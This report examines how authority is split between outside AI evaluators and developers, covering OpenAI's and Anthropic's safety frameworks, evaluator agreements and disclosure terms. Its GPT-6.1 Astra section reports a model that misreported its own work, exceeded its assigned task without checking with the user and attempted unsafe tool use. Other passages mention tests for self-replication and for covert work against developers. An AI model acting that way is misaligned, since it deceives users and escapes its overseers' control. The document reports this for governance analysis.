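# Who decides when outside evaluators find a problem in an AI model: the division of authority between evaluators and developers

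## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and what decisions are there to divide?

External evaluation of AI is the testing of AI models, or the review of the safety practices around them, by people outside the company that trained them. That company, the developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for example), also controls who may use the model. Outside testers bring knowledge that a developer's staff may lack, in virology for instance, and they have less to gain from a good result. When an evaluator finds that a model will help with something dangerous, the developer usually decides whether to carry on or to adopt a mitigation, a measure that lowers the risk. Mitigations include retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting who can use the model and delaying its release.

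Contracts, company rules and laws divide these decisions between evaluators and developers. A decision right is the recognised power to settle one particular question. Even a single test raises several questions, such as who picks the test, who sees the result, who may publish it and who has to act on it. An evaluator can have the right to decide some of these questions but not others, so the word "independent" conveys little about what an evaluator can do.

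### Nonprofits, companies and government institutes

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models from outside, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several of the most prominent are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, studies what models can do on their own and reviews developers' written risk assessments. METR's list of its 2026 work includes pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Apollo Research studies whether models might "covertly work against their developers' intentions", in OpenAI's words, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

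Commercial firms do some of this work too. Anthropic has been in contact with the consulting firm Accenture and with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

Governments have set up their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, and national law determines whether either can compel a developer to do anything. An international network, now called NAAIMES, has linked such bodies since November 2024. It has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union (NAAIMES, 2026).

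People disagree about who should do most of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for private evaluators under public supervision. They say that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that a government that did all the auditing would concentrate power over AI in one place. They also think a purely private system would decay into "compliance theater", so they want public authorities to set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. The argument about expertise is plausible, but several of the many co-authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

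The work varies as much as the organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes open-ended testing, methodology review and probing by subject experts. In open-ended testing, an outside team applies its own methods to a model. In methodology review, outsiders check how the developer ran its own experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks and score how much it helped. A methodology reviewer may never use the model. That can be sensible where an experiment needs computing power that only the developer has, but the reviewer then depends on the developer's account of what happened.

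### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

An early case shows that an evaluator can do useful work with little authority. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In preliminary experiments, it could not.

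OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model to report its tests and risks, describes the limits of ARC's testing. ARC had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). It never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the things that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but the final model was already out. In the acknowledgements of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanked its outside testers by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans to deploy the model.

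ARC's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit and took the name METR in December 2023. METR described its earlier work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, correcting observers who thought of it as the companies' auditor. It said it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to inform a deployment decision, and it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Its priority was the science of evaluation, which another body, perhaps a government, could later use to conduct audits.

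So ARC could run tests and form a view. It had no say in what followed.

### One model from training to update

"The decision to release" is only one of the decisions that matter, and it comes late. Imagine following one model through its life.

During training, the developer decides how large a model to build, what to train it on and whether to let the run continue. It also saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and an evaluator who can examine several of them may see when a behaviour first appeared. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators think a check at the end will miss behaviour that arises during training or when the company uses the model internally.

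Internal deployment often comes next, when the developer's own staff start using the model before anyone outside can. The decisions at this stage are which employees may use the model, what tools and systems it can reach, and how closely anyone monitors it. A model can do harm at this stage even if it never becomes a product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study this kind of risk.

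Testing before release overlaps with internal use. Most large developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what must be done about them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, internal teams usually assess what the model can do and then whether the mitigations are adequate, and outsiders may add to either assessment. Someone therefore has to decide whether a capability has crossed a threshold, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests, with the release decision at the end.

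Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the developer. The developer can release it to everyone, offer it to a few vetted customers, switch off certain abilities for the general public, or wait.

After release, the developer updates the model, the software around it or the filters, and decides each time whether the change is big enough to call for a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were one-off and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders renewed access. An evaluator's finding about the March version of a model may not apply to the version people are using in June.

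### The separate rights

Evaluators and developers divide the same set of rights at each of these stages. Whoever holds the right to set the scope chooses the question, and can exclude an awkward subject without interfering with a result. The right to obtain access covers the model, with or without its safeguards, as well as documents, staff and time. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would.

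The next right is to judge what the evidence means. METR (2026) did this in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected in particular to the weight Anthropic had put on a survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

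An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions without being free to publish all the evidence for them. In a case from November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions. He also wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which left the public without much of the evidence, and he accepted that this made the work harder for others to check.

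The four remaining rights are to recommend a mitigation, decide whether to adopt it, carry it out, and check that it worked. In practice, only the developer can carry out most mitigations, since no one else can retrain the model or rebuild the filter. Either the developer or the evaluator could do the check. If the developer keeps that right, it may tell an evaluator that it has fixed a problem, and the evaluator may have no way to verify this.

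The economics paper *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits any decision in an organisation into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to go ahead with, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the decision-makers' performance. Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They claim that where the people who manage a decision do not bear most of its financial consequences, the organisations that survive will give control to somebody else, because people who approve and grade their own proposals tend to serve themselves.

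Under this scheme, an evaluator who recommends a better filter initiates a decision, and one who retests the filter monitors it. The developer still ratifies the decision. Fama and Jensen also include rewards in monitoring, so an evaluator who can measure but cannot reward or penalise anyone does only about half of that step.

It is less clear how far the theory itself applies to AI models. Fama and Jensen wrote about private organisations that rest on voluntary contracts, and they expect decision control to protect those who bear the financial risk, such as shareholders. Someone harmed by the misuse of an AI model may own no shares and have signed no contract, so the theory gives no reason to expect that competition will produce a control system to protect that person. Part of the paper's argument favours the developer. Where a few people hold the detailed knowledge relevant to a decision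 and it is hard to pass on, Fama and Jensen think it efficient to let those people both manage and control the decision. Developers know their models best, but the argument depends on the same few people bearing the losses, and developers would bear only some of the losses from a dangerous model.

### Six levels of authority, and one finding

Evaluators' formal authority, meaning what a contract, rule or law entitles them to do, can be arranged in six levels. To tell the levels apart, suppose an evaluator tests a filter that should block requests for help with breaking into computer systems. Before release, it sends 200 such requests and 30 get through, a failure rate of 15%. It recommends that the developer rebuild the filter and hold the release until it has been retested.

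Two competent people could look at the same test result and disagree about whether the model is fit for release, so it matters whose view prevails. If 15% of attempts get through in 200 trials, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 10% to 20%. The risk also depends on how many attempts a user gets. If a user can try five times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If the developer closes an account at the first blocked request, that chance stays near 15% per account.

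1. With *private advice*, the evaluator must report the 15% to the developer and keep it confidential. The developer need not do anything. It may rebuild the filter, or release the model as it stands and leave the figure out of the system card. SecureBio's narrow reviews for Anthropic are close to this level, since SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

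2. A *publication right* lets the evaluator make the finding public without the developer's approval. The developer may have a redaction right, which lets it remove specified kinds of information, and it can still release the model the same afternoon. Any pressure has to come from customers, journalists or legislators who read the report. METR has this right at Anthropic under an agreement of October 2026, subject to limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. With a finding like this one the right is awkward to use, because news of a leaky filter also reaches the people who would like to get past it. The evaluator has to decide how much detail to print, and when.

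3. Under a *duty to respond*, the developer must adopt the recommendation or give its reasons for declining. It might answer that a second safeguard catches most of what the filter misses. The evaluator can then ask for evidence of that, and a bad reason is at least on record. The duty does not oblige the developer to have a good one. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a model that it released for anyone to download: it recorded which of its reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the others.

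4. *Access to the board* allows the evaluator to take the 15% past the managers who want to ship the model, to the directors who can overrule them. The directors must hear the finding. They can order a delay, or side with management. This helps most when the trouble is that bad news has not travelled upwards, and much less when the board already knows and wants the release anyway.

5. A *temporary hold* is the first level at which the developer must wait. Say that the evaluator can delay a release for 14 days. The developer may not release the model in that time, and both sides have work to do: the developer repairs the filter or disputes the test, and the evaluator tests again. If on day 15 the filter still fails 15% of the time, the developer can release the model regardless.

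6. With a *veto*, the developer may not release the model until the evaluator agrees. Suppose that the rebuilt filter lets through 4 requests in 200, or 2%. A user with five independent attempts would still succeed about one time in ten. The evaluator now has to say whether that is acceptable, and an adviser never had to. It shares the ratification of the release, and with it the blame for a needless delay or for a harmful model that it let through.

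An evaluator can hold a higher level of authority without holding the lower ones. A government body might hold a veto but be bound to secrecy, in which case the public would learn less from it than from a nonprofit that can only publish. Formal authority is also an inexact measure of influence. A developer may rebuild the filter on an evaluator's private advice because it trusts the evaluator's work. This kind of influence, which comes from better information rather than any formal right, is the evaluator's real authority.

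Each power also applies to a particular stage of a model's development or use. An evaluator that can veto release could keep the model from customers, but the developer's staff and the automated systems they run could still use it.

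## Who decides on release inside the companies?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the company's own executives or committees decide whether to release a model. Outsiders may supply evidence, and directors can sometimes intervene. The table compares the procedures in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

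| Company and version | Who prepares the assessment | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The CEO or the CEO's delegate | The board of directors | If OpenAI judges that a release warrants it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts, in a risk report | No single body; colleagues give feedback | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation | Compulsory in narrow circumstances, or if the Trust asks |
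| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Staff, in a safety case | No single body | The "appropriate" corporate governance body | Nobody named | Aims to inform governments of a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, who test the model before and after mitigation | Staff, in writing | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Board oversight applies | Qualified outside experts "as appropriate" |

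Microsoft's executives receive a recommendation, which must argue that mitigations have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability cannot go on general release until a governance body accepts the model's safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Neither company explains in much detail what its decision-makers should do with an outsider's objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their procedures, so the gaps are easier to see.

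### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI applies its framework to three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new way of causing such harm. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises to have them during development as well.

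OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or testing by outside evaluators.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

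The recommendation goes to the CEO or the CEO's delegate, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group is therefore an expert adviser to the CEO but only a weak check on the CEO's power. OpenAI does undertake to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

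The board of directors sits above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a release for as long as safety concerns remain. The directors can use these substantial powers at their discretion, but the framework does not require their approval before a release.

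Suppose an outside evaluator finds the leaky filter described earlier, which lets through 15% of harmful requests. The advisory group could treat the result as evidence and recommend rebuilding the filter. The CEO could accept that failure rate and release the model, and that decision would stand unless the board intervened. The evaluator has no part in the procedure after handing over the result.

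OpenAI also has a document written for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers its duties under Californian and European law. This framework applies to much smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting at roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI commits in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for further detail on who decides.

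### OpenAI's revisions since August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical threshold and had not worked out what safeguards one would need. It therefore wrote that it would halt further development of any model that reached the threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It expected to update its framework before any model got that far.

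On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By early September, it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra and classified it as Critical, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

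So a model seems to have reached Critical before the promised update appeared. OpenAI may well have specified suitable safeguards by then without publishing a new framework, which the wording permits. But OpenAI judged whether those safeguards met the standard, and the framework gave no outsider the right to decide that the halt still applied.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who do the preparatory work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

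OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by November, but it has described new practices. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and it was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November it had described, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

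OpenAI wrote in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is looser than the April 2025 framework, under which the group assesses every covered release. The difference may be careless drafting, since the wording comes from a blog post and not from the framework itself. If the next version of the framework uses the same wording, the group will have lost some of its formal standing.

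### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has held back a model based on its own tests. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the plan (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some, GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without checking with the user, and sometimes tried to use external tools when this was unsafe. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation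 and telling users what work it had done.

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a product it wants to sell, but weak evidence about the influence of evaluators, because the tests in these reports were OpenAI's own. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press accounts leave out who made it. They do not mention whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, the CEO made it, or the directors had any part in it.

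It is also unclear whether the framework required the delay. Its thresholds concern what a model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and a model can overstep its instructions without crossing any of them. OpenAI lists lying to a user as evidence against one of the arguments it may use to show that a High model is safe, but sets no threshold for it. The bar that Jain mentioned seems to be an additional OpenAI standard. An evaluator who thought a later model should be delayed for similar reasons would have no published threshold to cite.

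The delay may have been less final than the first headlines suggested. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and *Combatting adversarial distillation*, also from OpenAI, mentions a later GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay was separate from OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models that same month. Mint reported that the pause followed an incident with a different model.

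### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's procedure centres on a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and some internal ones, and has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. Anthropic "will usually" also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

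After deciding, the CEO and the officer normally send the approved report, the internal feedback and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. They do not need either body's consent.

They need both the board and the Trust to approve the report only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risks. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, since the argument can justify almost any release if competitors are careless enough. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would need that approval, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so would probably also judge whether the argument's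 role was major.

A comparable clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. The clause does not require special approval from OpenAI's directors.

Anthropic's reports do not coincide with its releases. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish its analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime.

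### What happened to the promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still set fixed conditions for deployment. Either the model's capabilities had to be well below the thresholds, or Anthropic had to have added the stronger safeguards and confirmed that the model needed nothing more.

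Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates the mitigations it plans to carry out whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide mitigations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and those that paused will lose their ability to do safety research.

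Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which concern models powerful enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
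- *Every competitor is careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument for their own. It will then delay as needed until its precautions match theirs.

If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. It added in version 3.1 that it may also pause in other circumstances.

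Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does not stop the others. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and the remaining commitments are easy to escape in a close race. The first does not apply if a competitor is nearly level, nor the second if even one competitor is careless.

The change also gives outside evaluators less leverage. Under the earlier versions, an evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could cite a rule that required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic now considers the same finding as it weighs risks and benefits. The loss of leverage is limited, because Anthropic wrote the old rule, judged when it applied, and could always amend it.

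### Must the companies consult outsiders, or act on what they find?

OpenAI's documents mostly treat consulting outside experts as optional. The company will bring in third parties to test a model "if we deem" that the release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for an independent opinion. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also "may solicit" expert input. The agreements with four evaluators that ITPro reported go beyond what these documents require. OpenAI connects the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

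Anthropic has accepted a firmer obligation and must complete an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review of any risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers see an almost complete report and may publish their criticisms and recommendations, but not confidential information.

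The trigger for a review is the weak point, because Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable and revised the definition in July 2026. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But the change also resolved a doubtful case so that Anthropic did not have to hold a review. The Trust's power to request a review is a better protection because it does not depend on the definition.

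Neither company promises to act on what an outsider finds. Anthropic asks its reviewers for recommendations but does not promise to adopt them or to explain why it declines them. When METR disputed part of a risk report in May 2026, the policy did not require Anthropic to answer. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The CEO and the officer may have made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

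About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had collected every required signature without judging whether the company should have released the model.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Even people with the right to approve a release cannot use it if they do not know about the release. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review major new models before their public release. In Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He also said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

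Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft at first denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft corrected itself and said Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also said the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later. Microsoft has admitted the central claim. The claim that the board did nothing is less certain, because the board could have properly reviewed the tests before approving them.

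Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing safety board approval only when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman, the CEO, nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it during the meeting. People in India had already used the model by the time the safety board approved it.

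## What rights do evaluators' agreements give them?

The companies' own rules give outsiders few firm rights, so what an evaluator can see and publish depends mainly on its agreement with each developer. These agreements became a public issue on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that he called on the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also take in evaluators with employee-level access, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

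An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the essay, describes the job more fully. With access comparable to an employee's, these evaluators could observe a model's training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to staff. They could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic added that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. It was offering evaluators the chance to observe its decisions and report on them, without a share in making them.

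Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The White House Accord, a one-page document that the leading developers signed later that month, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but does not specify how to carry it out. The companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

### The bargaining over publication

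Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried in The Indian Express). By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators, one person said.

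Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said not all of its discussions fit the description. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

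These denials are fairly narrow. Anthropic's reply does not rule out that it sought control in some of the talks, and a company that gives up the right to approve the full text can still remove the evidence for a finding. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. However, the claims about early October rest on anonymous sources, and the terms Anthropic announced a week later were more generous to METR than those the sources described.

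The companies have a serious case for some control. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators and have them give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. The companies also worry that evaluators could carry ideas to a rival. This worry is reasonable, since METR studied four competing developers at once in its pilot and has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Technology companies usually forbid outside firms to share commercially sensitive information.

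A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. Details of how a developer rewards a model in training are valuable to competitors, and an evaluator would examine the same details to find out why a model had learned to deceive people. A broad right to protect confidential information lets the developer decide in each case whether secrecy matters more than investigating the risk.

Reuters reported two protections under discussion that would have seriously hindered the evaluators. One was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak frankly to them. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, it would be hard to work under in a field of only a few dozen. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that the companies did not apply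 it to whole organisations, at least not to METR.

### The terms side by side

Three arrangements from 2026 show how much the terms vary. The earliest is the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

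The table draws on the executive summary of METR's report. It also draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic for Anthropic's terms, and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length, for OpenAI's terms. "Not stated" means that these accounts do not give the term, though the contracts may.

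| Term | METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four evaluators, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk of AI agents inside the companies running without human knowledge or permission | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: whether models subvert controls. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
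| Length | Four-week assessment window | Not stated | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: not stated |
| Evaluator's staff | Not stated | Six | Apollo: six. Others: not stated |
| Access to models | Most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not model architecture | Apollo and Transluce: selected public and unreleased models. METR: checkpoints from one run. Goodfire: model internals |
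| Access to records | Non-public information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | Internal systems, but not customer data or legally privileged information | Material relevant to each agreed question |
| Private talks with employees | Not stated | Anthropic encourages staff to share information; privacy not stated | Apollo: only with employees OpenAI selects; privacy not stated |
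| Publication right | Yes, for the joint public report | Yes | Apollo: yes, two reports. Transluce: not for results on internal-only models. Goodfire: plans to publish. METR: not stated |
| Redaction right | Any of a company's own non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Others: not stated |
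| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes; METR did so only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Apollo: yes, and explain their effect. Others: not stated |
| Right to withdraw | Companies could leave silently before approving any disclosure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to respond, or evaluator's say over release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

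The lack of information in the last row very probably means that the evaluators have no such rights, because a company that had let an outsider delay a release would have good reason to announce it. On the six levels of authority set out earlier, METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI have a publication right with redactions.

### The pilot and its silent exit

METR's pilot gave it more control over its public report than some earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit its reports to a company for approval. In the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then chose which non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied.

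A company could drop out for any reason until it approved disclosure of any non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that the company had taken part. METR offered this option partly to preserve its working relationships.

If a company learned from its private report that METR thought its precautions were weak, it could withdraw, and the public report would cover one fewer company. METR named four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and then withdrew. This matters to anyone generalising from the report, because companies that expect a bad result have the strongest motive to leave. Letting companies withdraw unannounced also has advantages. It makes joining less risky, so METR might have had fewer participants if it had insisted on announcing every withdrawal. A company that leaves also keeps whatever METR has told it privately.

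The pilot's rules on redaction also favoured the companies. METR could include non-public information in the report only if the company concerned approved each item, and the company could refuse without showing that disclosure would do harm. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that the companies withheld nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, but that the report lost some interesting supporting detail without marking the gaps. METR called its standard for mentioning redactions subjective and said that the pilot's design did not provide robust accountability.

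### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's October terms reverse the presumption about redaction, at least for METR. METR can publish what it learns unless it falls into one of a few narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

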